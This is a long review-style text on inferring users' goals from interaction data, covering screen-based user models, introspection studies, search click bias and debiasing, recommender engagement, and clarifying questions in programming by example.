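In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) asked users to grade a system's conclusions about them. The system turns screenshots, emails and notifications into statements about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 10. When it writes a new statement, it searches for related earlier ones and revises them. For example, it might record that a user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and later that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with confidence 6. It combines these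 into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with confidence 10. The two observations don't establish that the user is distracted, since someone planning an office party could leave the same record.

In the first trial, 18 people ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged whether a sample of its statements was accurate. They accepted 76 percent overall and all of those with the highest confidence. The researchers measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the user accepted the statement, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and assigning 50 percent to every statement scores 0.25. The system scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.18 it would have scored by assigning 76 percent to every statement.

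Five people then ran an assistant built on the system for five days while it monitored their screens. All were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of those acquaintances, because installing such a program takes a lot of trust. They accepted 79 percent of the statements and rated a quarter of the assistant's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. This time, though, the Brier score was 0.28, no better than always saying 50 percent, while always saying 79 percent would have scored about 0.17. Shaikh and colleagues describe the system as calibrated in both trials, which overstates the second result. They explain that most of the error came from underconfidence, which they prefer to overconfidence. That preference is probably right for an assistant that acts on its beliefs.

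A statement can also be accurate without revealing a goal. Examples are that one participant "is an employee at" a certain company and that another "values their privacy", which is true of nearly everyone. A participant in the email trial suggested, as a compliment, that people should use the system instead of asking for zodiac signs, but horoscopes seem accurate because their statements fit almost anyone. Researchers could check whether the system's statements are also this general by mixing in statements about other participants and counting how many of those each participant accepts.

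The email trial compared the full system only with two cut-down versions of itself, and users accepted between 73 and 76 percent of the statements from each. When users ranked the versions, the full system won 62 percent of its comparisons, while the others won 46 and 42 percent. Ranking therefore revealed a difference that the yes-or-no ratings did not show. Neither method shows which goals the system failed to mention.

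Participants quickly explained why factual statements were true, pointing to particular websites, files or messages. They found it harder to trace statements about feelings and values to anything on the screen, such as a statement that one of them was unhappy with their job, although they had marked these as correct too. One participant felt "so validated" by a statement that unread email was causing them stress. The statement may have been true, but the participant's liking it doesn't confirm that.

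One mistake in the email trial had a simpler cause. Someone received a phishing email, and the system inferred with fairly high confidence that its contents reflected that person's own interests, though the emails people receive mostly reflect what the senders wanted.

In the follow-up study, *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) examined what people did instead of what they said they did. They used a month of phone recordings from 20 people, about 1,800 hours, and had a language model label more than 360,000 actions. They then trained a model for each person to predict that person's next action, and a second language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by its similarity to what the person did. Although the user might have done thousands of other things, 17.1 percent of predictions scored at least 0.5, as did 26 percent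 of those in which the model was highly confident. The average score was 39 percent higher than that of the best alternative.

The labels were also imperfect. When checked against descriptions written by people for three ten-minute computer sessions, the best version of the labelling method scored 0.70. The larger problem is that a prediction can be correct even when the inferred goal is wrong, as with the hotel booking.

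### One activity at several levels

A user's account can be true and still differ from the one another user, or the same user an hour later, would give. In the 1980s, the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed a theory of this that arranges Anscombe's many true descriptions of one action by level. The lower levels describe how someone does something, and the higher ones why. Typing numbers into cells, filling in a budget and applying for a grant could all describe the same ten minutes of work. According to Vallacher and Wegner, experiments show that people tend to settle on the highest level at which they can still perform the action, so they think about its purpose while it goes smoothly and turn to the details when it gets difficult.

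If this is right, people's skill partly determines what they say when they think aloud. The novices in *GUIDE* talked about aligning objects and looking for a menu item. An expert making the same poster might have talked about making it look less crowded. The novices may have wanted that too, but they were busy working out how to use the tool. A system that inferred this higher-level goal from their clicks could still be right about what they wanted, even though its answer differed from their narration.

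The theory also implies that asking can change the answer. *The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984) describes two experiments designed to test the idea that people can adopt a new understanding of what they are doing and then continue the action as they now understand it. Suppose an assistant tells a user who is idly tidying folders that they seem to be getting ready for their tax return. The user may like the idea, agree, and start looking for receipts. The assistant's statement was wrong when it was made, but the user's answer and later behaviour would both support it.

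### Reasons that sound right

People also give reasons that had little or no influence on what they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 passers-by at a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly. In Davidson's terms, a fine weave may have been a reason to like the stockings, but it can't have been the reason for choosing that pair, because the other three had it too.

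In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising the related pair roughly doubled how often students gave the target answer, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but when asked why they had said Tide, they said it was the best-known brand, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

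Nisbett and Wilson explain this by suggesting that people judge what would plausibly cause their behaviour, much as an observer would, rather than remembering what caused it. Their paper describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tests this. Participants read a woman's job application and rated her. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings, and a separate group that hadn't seen the application guessed what the influence would be.

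For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the participants' estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, how sympathetic they thought she would be and how flexible, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. The two groups agreed closely throughout, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. So people were accurate only when the common explanation happened to be right.

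Studies that ask users to grade an inferred reason may measure only how plausible the reason sounds. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about why people do things, so it will tend to produce plausible reasons. If users then judge those reasons by their plausibility, they will confirm them whether or not the reasons had anything to do with their clicks. For example, a person who clicked on the first hotel in a list because it was first may sincerely confirm that they were drawn by its reviews.

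Nisbett and Wilson point out several weaknesses in this evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. Some people may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have looked silly. A word pair that made "Tide" more likely needn't have been the main cause of the answer, so a student who said they chose Tide because their mother used it may have been partly right. Critics have also reanalysed the job-application data and concluded that the participants did have some access to their reasons.

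These studies are also limited because they compare groups. They show that position influenced the choice of stockings in general, but not that any particular shopper was mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this limit by using a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

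Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, the total was at most 26 percent. People explained choices they hadn't made with about as much length, detail, emotion and confidence as their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been reasons for the original choice. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by mentioning a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

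The choice of face had no consequences, and someone who had just paid for a hotel would presumably notice a confirmation for a different one. But many choices in software have similarly low stakes. Someone who picks one of thirty stock photographs for a slide, or one of four suggested replies, may not remember which it was and could give equally good reasons for choosing another. A log would at least record correctly which one they picked.

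People also make the opposite error. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action. Their later preferences also shifted. A user's answer to "is this what you wanted?" may therefore depend on how they reached the result.

### When users' accounts are worth having

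Most of these experiments concern the causes of a choice, while inferring a goal often means identifying a plan. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own plans, emotions and evaluations, and about what they are attending to. There is little reason to doubt a user who reports a plan, such as "I'm looking for a hotel for Friday", but an explanation of a choice, such as "I picked this one for the reviews", deserves more suspicion. The difference isn't always clear. A user who set out to find the cheapest hotel can say so, but someone who had only a vague wish for a decent room may answer just as readily with a goal made up on the spot.

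The accuracy of people's reports also depends on when researchers ask for them. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarised debate over introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended thinking aloud, arguing that people can report the thoughts they are attending to with little distortion, as long as nobody asks them to explain those thoughts. Someone who has to explain a choice afterwards must remember what happened and fill the gaps by inference, which can produce a plausible but inaccurate story. The two positions are more compatible than they may seem, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked for explanations after the fact, and they say their studies can't rule out accurate reports from people whom a researcher has coached and interrupts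 mid-thought.

By this standard, the narration in *GUIDE* is good evidence for statements such as "I'm going to align these objects" and "I can't find Layer Mask". It is weaker evidence for why someone preferred one font to another. Users' ratings of a system's statements at the end of a five-day trial are weaker still, especially when a statement concerns a motive and the user has only just read it.

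Thinking aloud can slow people down, and having to justify each step may change how they work. People also don't mention what they do without thinking, so someone who saves a file every few minutes will rarely say so. Someone absorbed in a difficult problem may stop talking just when a researcher would most like to know what they are trying to do.

Researchers could also ask for the goal before the first click, when the user has no choice to justify yet. If a person says "the cheapest" beforehand and "the best reviews" afterwards, they have either changed their goal or given a reason that sounds better. The log may help researchers tell which. For example, sorting by price and then reading reviews for ten minutes would suggest that the goal changed. But asking early misses goals that come up later, and it may lead people who only meant to browse to settle on a goal.

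## Click and viewing logs from search engines and recommender systems

Search engines and recommender systems record the query, the items shown and what the person did next. The people in these logs are pursuing their own goals, but the logs don't record those goals, so researchers have to infer them from the query or from later behaviour.

### Sorting searches by purpose

Andrei Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002) divides searches into three kinds. In a navigational search, the user wants to reach a particular site. In an informational search, they want to read about something. In a transactional search, they want to do something on a site, such as shop or download a file. Someone who types "Greyhound Bus" probably wants the company's site, but they could also be writing a history of American transport.

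Broder used two methods to measure how common each kind was. Between June and November 2001, he used a pop-up window to ask random users of the search engine AltaVista what they were trying to do. About one in ten responded, giving 3,190 usable answers. He also read 400 queries from AltaVista's log and guessed the purpose of each.

| Purpose | Survey | Log |
|---|---|---|
| navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
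| informational | about 39% | 48% |
| transactional | about 36% | 30% |

In both columns, "informational" is whatever remains after the other two categories, so a transactional search that a reader of the log fails to recognise is counted as informational. This may explain part of the gap. The survey also had trouble with transactional searches, because its multiple-choice questions covered only online shopping and downloads, which made up about 22 percent. Broder estimated 36 percent after reading 200 searches alongside the users' explanations of what they were looking for.

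The table omits the largest disagreement between the survey and the log, which concerns searches with sexual content. These made up about 12 percent of the log but less than 1 percent of the survey answers, and Broder removed them from the log sample before classifying it. The survey and the log sample also covered different searches, so similar percentages don't show how often he guessed an individual user's purpose correctly. He wrote that inferring a user's purpose from the query is "usually a wild guess".

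Daniel Rose and Danny Levinson had more evidence to work with in 2004, because they looked at the results users received, what those users clicked and how they reworded their queries. *Why Is Web Search So Hard... to Evaluate?* (Rose, 2004) lists the ten goals they identified, such as getting advice or finding out where to buy a product. Less than a third of the queries were for the kind of information-seeking that older library systems were built for. One of the ten goals is to get a list of sites that might help with "some underlying, unspecified goal". The example query is "travel", and probably no one could infer a more specific goal from that word.

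Jansen, Booth and Spink, in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries* (2008), used a program to classify more than 1.5 million queries, and it labelled over 80 percent as informational. Broder's figure was 48 percent, and the difference probably has more to do with how each study defined the categories than with any change in users. The program's labels matched people's labels on 74 percent of 400 queries, and the purpose of the rest was vague or mixed. But those people had only read the queries, so the 74 percent measures how often the program agreed with other observers, not how often it identified the user's goal.

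### What a click says about a result

A user may click a search result because they want it, because it is at the top, or because the alternatives are worse. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, separated these explanations by tracking students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten set questions. In the first phase, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often.

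Either the first result was usually better or the students trusted Google to put the best one first. In the second phase, 22 students saw the normal ranking, a version with the top two results swapped, or the whole list in reverse. None suspected any manipulation. Separate judges saw the results in random order and rated how promising each one looked. The table counts clicks on the top two results when the judges preferred one of them.

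| Ranking | Better result | Clicked only first | Clicked only second | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | first | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| normal | second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| swapped | first | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| swapped | second | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |

The first result still got more clicks. If position made no difference, each result would have done equally well when it was the better one. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the 120 result pages came from at most 22 students and the significance test treated each page as independent. Joachims, Granka and colleagues call this effect trust bias. The trust may be reasonable, since a result's rank is evidence of its quality if Google usually ranks well. But it means a click on the first result partly reflects the user's opinion of Google.

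Reversing the list showed that clicks also depend on the other results a user sees. Students looked at more results but clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. The judges ranked the results clicked in the top five positions 3.27th best on average, compared with 2.67th in the other two conditions. So a click may only mean that a result was the best the user had seen.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues therefore recommend treating clicks as comparisons. If a user clicks the first, third and fifth results, the third presumably looked more promising than the second, and the fifth more promising than the second and fourth. In the first phase, preferences inferred this way agreed with a judge's 81 percent of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time. The rule did about as well on the swapped and reversed lists. Joachims and others (2007) later found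 that such comparisons also hold between results from successive rewordings of a query.

The rule assumes that people saw the results they skipped, which is usually but not always true. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second result 83 percent of the time and the first result 74 percent.

This kind of test can easily mislead. A different rule, which treats a clicked result as better than the unclicked one just below it, scored 84 percent in the first phase. But Google's ranking was already fairly good, so the rule would have scored 62 percent even if a user had blindly clicked the first result every time. On the swapped and reversed lists, it scored only 67 and 70 percent.

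### Correcting for position

Comparing clicked results with skipped ones has a drawback: it can only produce preferences that contradict the existing order. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that a program trained on these preferences tends to turn the ranking upside down. They start instead from a simple model in which a user clicks a result if they examine it and find it relevant:

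$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined}) \times P(\text{relevant})$$

Suppose the hotel at rank 1 gets a click 27 percent of the time and the hotel at rank 5 gets one 15 percent of the time. If users examine rank 1 with probability 0.9 and rank 5 with probability 0.3, the relevance of the first hotel is 0.27 / 0.9 = 0.3 and that of the second is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. More people would want the hotel at rank 5 if they saw it, even though it gets fewer clicks.

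Inverse propensity weighting applies the same correction to individual clicks. It counts each click as one divided by the propensity, which is the probability that the user examined the result. In 1,000 searches, the 270 clicks at rank 1, where the propensity is 0.9, count as 300, and the 150 clicks at rank 5, where it is 0.3, count as 500. Unclicked results add nothing, so the method doesn't require deciding whether the user rejected them or never saw them.

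This weighting is valid only if every relevant result has some chance of being examined, since no weight can recover clicks on a hotel that nobody sees. The examination probabilities must also be right. If an analyst uses 0.2 for rank 5 instead of 0.3, the 150 clicks count as 750 instead of 500. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) shows that the bias disappears when these probabilities are accurate, but the variance still depends on them. At a rank that one user in a hundred examines, each click counts as 100, so a few accidental clicks can make a hotel look popular.

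The examination probability must also depend only on things the analyst can observe. Suppose people in a hurry look only at the top three hotels and prefer hotels near the station. The few people who reach the hotel at rank 5 are then unusually patient, and weighting their clicks won't show what people in a hurry would have thought of it.

The simple model also leaves out trust bias. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first much more, so under this model the whole difference would be due to relevance. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel note that a more detailed model of clicking could include trust, but that would add another effect to estimate.

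Examination probabilities are hard to estimate from clicks alone. The rank 5 hotel's click rate of 0.15 could be an examination probability of 0.3 times a relevance of 0.5, but it could also be 0.6 times 0.25, which would make the hotel less relevant than the one at rank 1. If each hotel always appears at the same rank, more clicks can't distinguish these explanations, just as behaviour in one environment couldn't identify a user's reward function. Moving the hotel to another rank helps. If its click rate rises from 0.15 at rank 5 to 0.45 at rank 1, and its relevance is the same in both places, people examine rank 1 three times as often as rank 5. The hotel originally at rank 5 is then about 1.7 times (0.45 / 0.27) as relevant as the one originally at rank 1, whatever the exact examination rates are.

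Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out how much results must move between ranks for a popular type of model that predicts clicks with two neural networks. One network scores a result's content, and the other scores circumstances such as its position. It is enough for one result to appear at ranks 1 and 2, another at ranks 2 and 3, and so on, until shared results connect all the ranks. Similar results can replace identical ones if the model gives similar items similar scores. On a travel site, two nearly identical hotels at ranks 1 and 5 would provide almost the same information as one hotel that moved between those ranks.

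Hager and colleagues studied these models because of reports that they get worse when engineers train them on clicks from a good ranking. A good ranking rarely puts the same or similar results at very different positions, so it may not provide the necessary chain. They also find that a good ranking can amplify a model's errors if the model misdescribes how people click and its errors are related to position, but that the ranking adds no bias if the model is correct.

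These findings come from theory and simulations, and the problem may be smaller in practice. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) tested for it on a large log from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Position and relevance were probably related in that log, as the explanation requires, but this had no significant effect on the models. The paper also reports a possible mismatch between experts' relevance ratings and users' clicks, which makes it harder to tell whether one model is better than another.

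Even a perfect correction gives only the proportion of people who would click a result if they examined it. That may be enough to rank hotels, but it doesn't show whether those people want the cheapest hotel, that particular hotel or any decent one.

### Searches that end without a click

When someone searches and clicks nothing, they may have given up or found what they needed on the results page. Rose gives the example of a search for "first woman in space", where the summary of the second result names Valentina Tereshkova, so the user has no reason to click. The same is true of a user who asks for 100 dollars in euros and gets the answer above the results.

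A large number of clicks can also be a good or a bad sign. A person buying a camera may click a lot because the search is going well, moving from a page about types of camera to reviews and then a price comparison. A person looking for one particular site may click just as much because the search engine has ranked the wrong sites first. To tell whether the clicks were a good sign, an analyst would need to know the goal, which the clicks are supposed to help infer.

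Kyle Williams and colleagues reported in 2016 that a model using reading times and touch gestures on phones could distinguish satisfied users who hadn't clicked from dissatisfied ones with 75 percent accuracy. The model is useful for estimating how often a search engine fails, but it still misclassifies about one user in four. Viewing time is ambiguous because a person who looks at the screen for twenty seconds may be reading the answer or still searching for it.

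Reading time also means different things in different tasks. Joachims, Granka and colleagues cite earlier research in which it indicated interest in news stories. They also cite a study by Diane Kelly and Nicholas Belkin in which it varied so much between people and tasks that it didn't indicate whether a document was relevant to a search.

AI-written summaries have made this ambiguity more common. In browsing data from March 2025, the Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits with a summary and 16 percent without. The summaries may have answered their questions, or people may have accepted a wrong answer and left. Google doesn't add a summary to every query, so the two groups of searches also differed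 in other ways.

Another option is to look for signs of success later in the session. Hienert and Mutschke suggest judging a search feature, such as suggested search terms, by how often users go on to take actions such as bookmarking a record. They add that researchers should choose these signs through user studies that check which actions go along with people's own impression that the system helped. Researchers also can't tell from a log that a user needed a feature the system doesn't have.

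### Engagement and what people say they want

Recommender systems have the same problem with position. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes methods that assume examination depends only on an item's position and a click on an examined item depends only on its relevance. The aim is to recover the user's true preference. But a user who sees every option and chooses freely may still wish later that they had chosen differently.

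In a 2022 model by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, a user has both impulsive and considered preferences, and a platform trying to make the user happy sees only their engagement, meaning how much they consume. Suppose two people each watch 30 short videos in an evening. One enjoys them and would do it again, while the other meant to watch two and go to bed. After the platform makes a change, both watch 40 the next evening. If the new videos are better, this may be good for both people. If the videos are only harder to stop watching, the second person is worse off. In either case, the log records ten more videos for each person.

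Kleinberg and colleagues show that more engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on how the content changes. Engagement can therefore still be useful evidence, and content that people watch for a long time isn't necessarily bad for them. But a platform needs other information to tell whether a change that raised engagement also made users happier.

In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about the posts that the engagement-based ranking chose for them and the posts a chronological feed would have shown. The ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which participants said made them feel worse about that side. Participants didn't prefer the political posts the ranking chose. This finding covers only political posts, so it doesn't show that people would have preferred a chronological feed overall.

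The researchers also tried ranking posts by what people said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers by showing people more from their own side. Stated preferences have the limits of any self-report. A person may say they want serious news because they would like to be the sort of person who wants it, and still have good reasons for watching football after work. When stated preferences and behaviour disagree, at least one of them is an incomplete measure of what the person wants, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

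### Several goals in one browsing session

A 2010 analysis by Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins found that search accounted for only about a sixth of page visits. In *Learning to Represent Human Motives for Goal-directed Web Browsing* (2021), Jiang, Lee and colleagues studied whole browsing sessions in logs from Microsoft's Edge browser. They estimated that a session could serve more than five goals on average if it had ten page visits, and fewer than fourteen if it had sixty. Only about 16 percent of sessions with a financial goal had no other kind of goal.

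These figures depend on how the researchers labelled the goals, which they did without asking any of the users. They took 135 goals from psychological research, such as staying healthy, and wrote search queries for each one. For the goal of being likeable and making friends, one query was "how to be charismatic". They added related queries, ran them all through Bing, and labelled the top five pages for each query with the corresponding goal. A program trained on these pages then assigned goals to the pages in the Edge logs, using only each page's title and website.

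On Bing pages held back from training, the program scored 55 percent for the exact goal and 83 percent for the broader category. These scores measure how well it reproduced the Bing labels, which may not match a particular reader's goal. For example, someone who reads a page on how to be charismatic may want to make friends, but they may also be preparing for a job interview or editing the page.

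Errors this frequent could produce many of the goals by themselves. Suppose all ten pages in a session serve one goal, and the program labels 5.5 of them correctly on average and scatters the other 4.5 at random over the remaining goals. It would then report about 5.4 goals, close to the figure for real sessions. For sixty pages, the same calculation gives about 25 goals, well above the reported figure, so the real errors must be less scattered. Most of the program's errors on the Bing pages did stay within the right category. People certainly pursue several goals in one session, but this study can't show how many.

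Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the goal labels helped predict which pages people would visit. When their system did not use a person's browsing history from before the session, its top recommendation was a page the user went on to visit 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.7 percent for a similar system without the labels. The labels therefore contain some information about what people do next, but a label can help predict a visit without being the reason for it. To test how well the system grouped pages by goal, the researchers scored its groups by how closely they matched those of a program that sorts pages by topic. If a couple planning a wedding visited a florist, a hotel and a bank, a system that correctly grouped the three pages together would have lost marks because the pages are on different topics.

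Session boundaries may also split activity that serves a single goal. Jiang and colleagues started a new session after every break of at least 30 minutes and left out sessions with fewer than ten page visits. But 37 percent of repeat visits to a page came about a day to a few days after the previous visit. Some of these visits were probably habitual, such as checking the news, but in others people will have been returning to something they hadn't finished.

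## Experiments on telling the candidate goals apart

When a click fits several goals, a system can wait for the user to return after something has changed, since their next actions may show which goal they have. It can also ask the user, show them the possible explanations for the click, or use an interface where different goals require different clicks. Researchers have tested asking and showing on people, but have tested waiting and changing the interface mainly on simulated agents.

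### Waiting for the goals to diverge

Suppose a month after the first hotel search the same user searches in a second city, again sorts by price and again clicks the first result. If the user's goal hasn't changed, it can't have been one particular hotel in the first city.

| Candidate goal | After first search | Likelihood of second search | Product | After second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cheapest hotel | 0.563 | 0.9 | 0.506 | 0.91 |
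| any decent hotel | 0.250 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.09 |
| this particular hotel | 0.188 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A second search in the first city, with the same hotel at the top, would have raised "the cheapest hotel" only to 0.70.

The 0.91 holds only if the user had the same goal in both searches. Someone who returned to a familiar hotel in the first city may have no favourite in the second and take the cheapest. The observer then learns nothing from the second search about the goal of the first. If goals persist only half the time, and users otherwise pick a new one with the original prior probabilities, the probability that the user wanted the cheapest hotel in the first search is 0.75, and the probability that they wanted that particular hotel is still 0.09. A cleaner test would be a second search in the first city, in a week when a different hotel is cheapest, because the user could still pursue any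 of the three goals there.

A program can work out beforehand which actions will help tell the candidate goals apart. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) describes a version of the landmark algorithm that gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share. For the clerk in Rome, logging in and opening a message belong to both routines, so each might count as one half, while the download belongs to only one routine and counts as one. After the login and the message, both routines have reached half of their total weight. The download then completes the first routine's total and leaves the second at half. The weighting limits how much the login counts, but it can't break the tie before the download.

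Goals that lie close together take longer to tell apart. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) tests programs that revise their guess after each new observation of a simulated agent, and scores them partly by how soon they settle on the right goal. A harder test added nine destinations, giving each problem 19 candidates in clusters. Three versions designed to save computation then called the planner 154 to 217 percent more often. The agent's route is also less informative in this layout, because neighbouring destinations share most of the way and the agent may have nearly arrived when the paths part.

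When a person books hotels, the search that distinguishes between their possible goals may come a year later or never. Until then, the assistant is of little use, and the system has to keep a record of where the person has stayed in case it later helps identify their goal.

### Choosing a question

An assistant that asks gets its evidence sooner. To compare possible questions, it needs a measure of how uncertain it is, and the usual one is entropy, which is measured in bits:

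$$H = -\sum_{g} P(g)\,\log_2 P(g)$$

Entropy is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally probable. After the first hotel search, it is 1.42 bits. The expected information from a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. If users answer truthfully, the three obvious questions compare as follows.

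| Question | Chance of "yes" | Expected information | Expected uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want the cheapest? | 0.56 | 0.99 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Would any decent hotel do? | 0.25 | 0.81 bits | 0.61 bits |
| Do you want this hotel? | 0.19 | 0.70 bits | 0.72 bits |

"Do you want the cheapest?" is the best yes-or-no question because its answer is the hardest to predict. A "yes" identifies the goal, and a "no" leaves the other two goals with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Asking the user to choose from a list of all three goals would identify the goal with one question, but the user would have more to read.

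A leading question can change the ranking of the questions. Few people object to a low price, so some users who would take any decent hotel will agree that they want the cheapest. If half of those users agree, the expected information from that question falls from 0.99 to 0.65 bits, which is less than "Do you want this hotel?" provides. After a "yes", the probability that the user wants the cheapest hotel is then 0.82 instead of 1.

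Measuring questions in bits also gives every distinction between goals equal importance. If the hotel has just sold out, an assistant looking for a replacement mainly needs to know whether the user wanted that hotel specifically, so it should ask about that even though the question has the least expected information.

The table has no row for a user who hasn't decided between price and comfort. Such a user has no true answer to any of these questions but will probably answer anyway, and the assistant would record the answer as a goal the user had all along. An extra option such as "I haven't decided" would help, if people are willing to choose it.

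### A test of clarifying questions

The best evidence on asking the user comes from programming by example, in which a user gives a few examples of the result they want and the software looks for a rule that produces the rest. The examples correspond to the interaction log, and the intended rule corresponds to the goal. The number of rules that fit the examples can reach 10<sup>30</sup>. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of narrowing them down.

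In one example, a user wants a list of all the authors in a bibliography and highlights two names. The software finds several rules that fit and runs them on the rest of the document. At the first place where the best rule and one of its rivals disagree, it asks the user whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or neither. It then adds the answer to its examples and starts the search again. In effect, the software looks through the user's own data for a case where the candidates diverge, instead of waiting for one to turn up.

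The software asks about the first disagreement it finds among at most ten alternatives, without calculating which question would be most informative. The intended result may therefore not be among the options, in which case the user has to supply another example by hand. Even so, no participant needed more than five rounds of questions for any one field.

The second method lets users browse the rules, which the software paraphrases in English, and swap any part for one of five alternatives. In the study, 29 participants extracted data from three files: a list of banks, a page of shopping results and a log from a biology experiment. Each person did one task with the basic interface, one with the questions and one with the browser. The researchers counted errors at 31 places where they knew mistakes were likely.

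| | Questions | Browsing |
|---|---|---|
| fewer errors than the basic interface | yes (p = 0.01) | yes (p = 0.06) |
| participants who used it | 27 of 29 | 13 of 29 |
| average usefulness out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Mayer and colleagues call both reductions in errors significant, though the reduction for browsing does not meet the usual threshold of p < 0.05. They found no significant difference in errors between the two methods, and neither method detectably changed completion time. Surprisingly, fewer than half opened the browser, although most participants had programming experience. They suggest that people who had the browser may have made fewer errors only because they spent longer looking at the screen.

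The study's participants had an unusually easy question to answer because they were given a sample of the correct output, so they had a settled goal and something to check the options against. People who aren't sure what they want from a document would have neither. Dropout may also have made the software look better than it is, since more than 50 other people left before finishing the last task, although the error counts do include the tasks they completed.

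Participants also did not become significantly more willing to trust the finished rule on other files. Their caution is sensible, because the questions only cover disagreements in the current file, and two rules that agree everywhere in it may still differ in the next one.

### Saying why while showing how

Clicks pose the same problem in programming by demonstration, where a user performs a task once, such as reserving a table, and the software turns the recording into a script that it can run again. *APPINITE* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018) describes a user who taps on a steakhouse in a list of search results. The tap could mean the restaurant with that name, the second item in the list, the closest restaurant in the neighbourhood or the cheapest steakhouse. All four readings reproduce the original tap, but they can select different restaurants when the script runs on another evening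 and the list has changed.

More demonstrations could distinguish the candidate goals, but people rarely want to give more than a few. Li and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which untrained users were bad at choosing examples that differed in useful ways. For example, if someone demonstrates the task twice and the cheapest steakhouse is second on the list both times, the second demonstration gives the software almost no new information.

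One system asks the user to explain a tap in their own words. It first holds the tap back so that the app stays on the current screen and the user can still see the options. If the user says "a steakhouse in Midtown East" and two restaurants fit, the system highlights both and asks what else distinguishes the one they tapped. The highlighting lets the user see where their description is too broad, which they might not notice from the words alone.

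To find out whether people give useful reasons, the researchers had 45 crowd workers narrate tasks on a simulated phone. They told all of them to narrate in a way that would still help if the app's data changed, and gave half of them detailed instructions with examples. The researchers discarded 32 percent of the responses as irrelevant or lazy, though a real assistant would have to handle those too. Of the remaining descriptions, 88 percent of those from workers without the detailed instructions, and all of those from workers with them, gave a reason that could apply to new data, such as picking the highest-rated action film.

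The researchers then had six people use the system in 20 scenarios from eight apps. The system derived the intended description on the first try in 106 of 120 cases (88 percent), and the participants fixed the rest by rewording. But the researcher had pointed to both the item to tap and the feature to mention, so the result shows how well the system interpreted reasons that participants were given, not whether people can report their own reasons accurately. The study also didn't compare the system with any other.

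In a later study, Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) found that users who described tasks in plain language often used ambiguous or vague concepts, especially when they specified conditions. For example, "Book it if it's cheap" could mean cheaper than the alternatives, cheaper than last time or under 80 euros. In their solution, the user and the software work out such concepts together, which improves the description but adds to the user's work.

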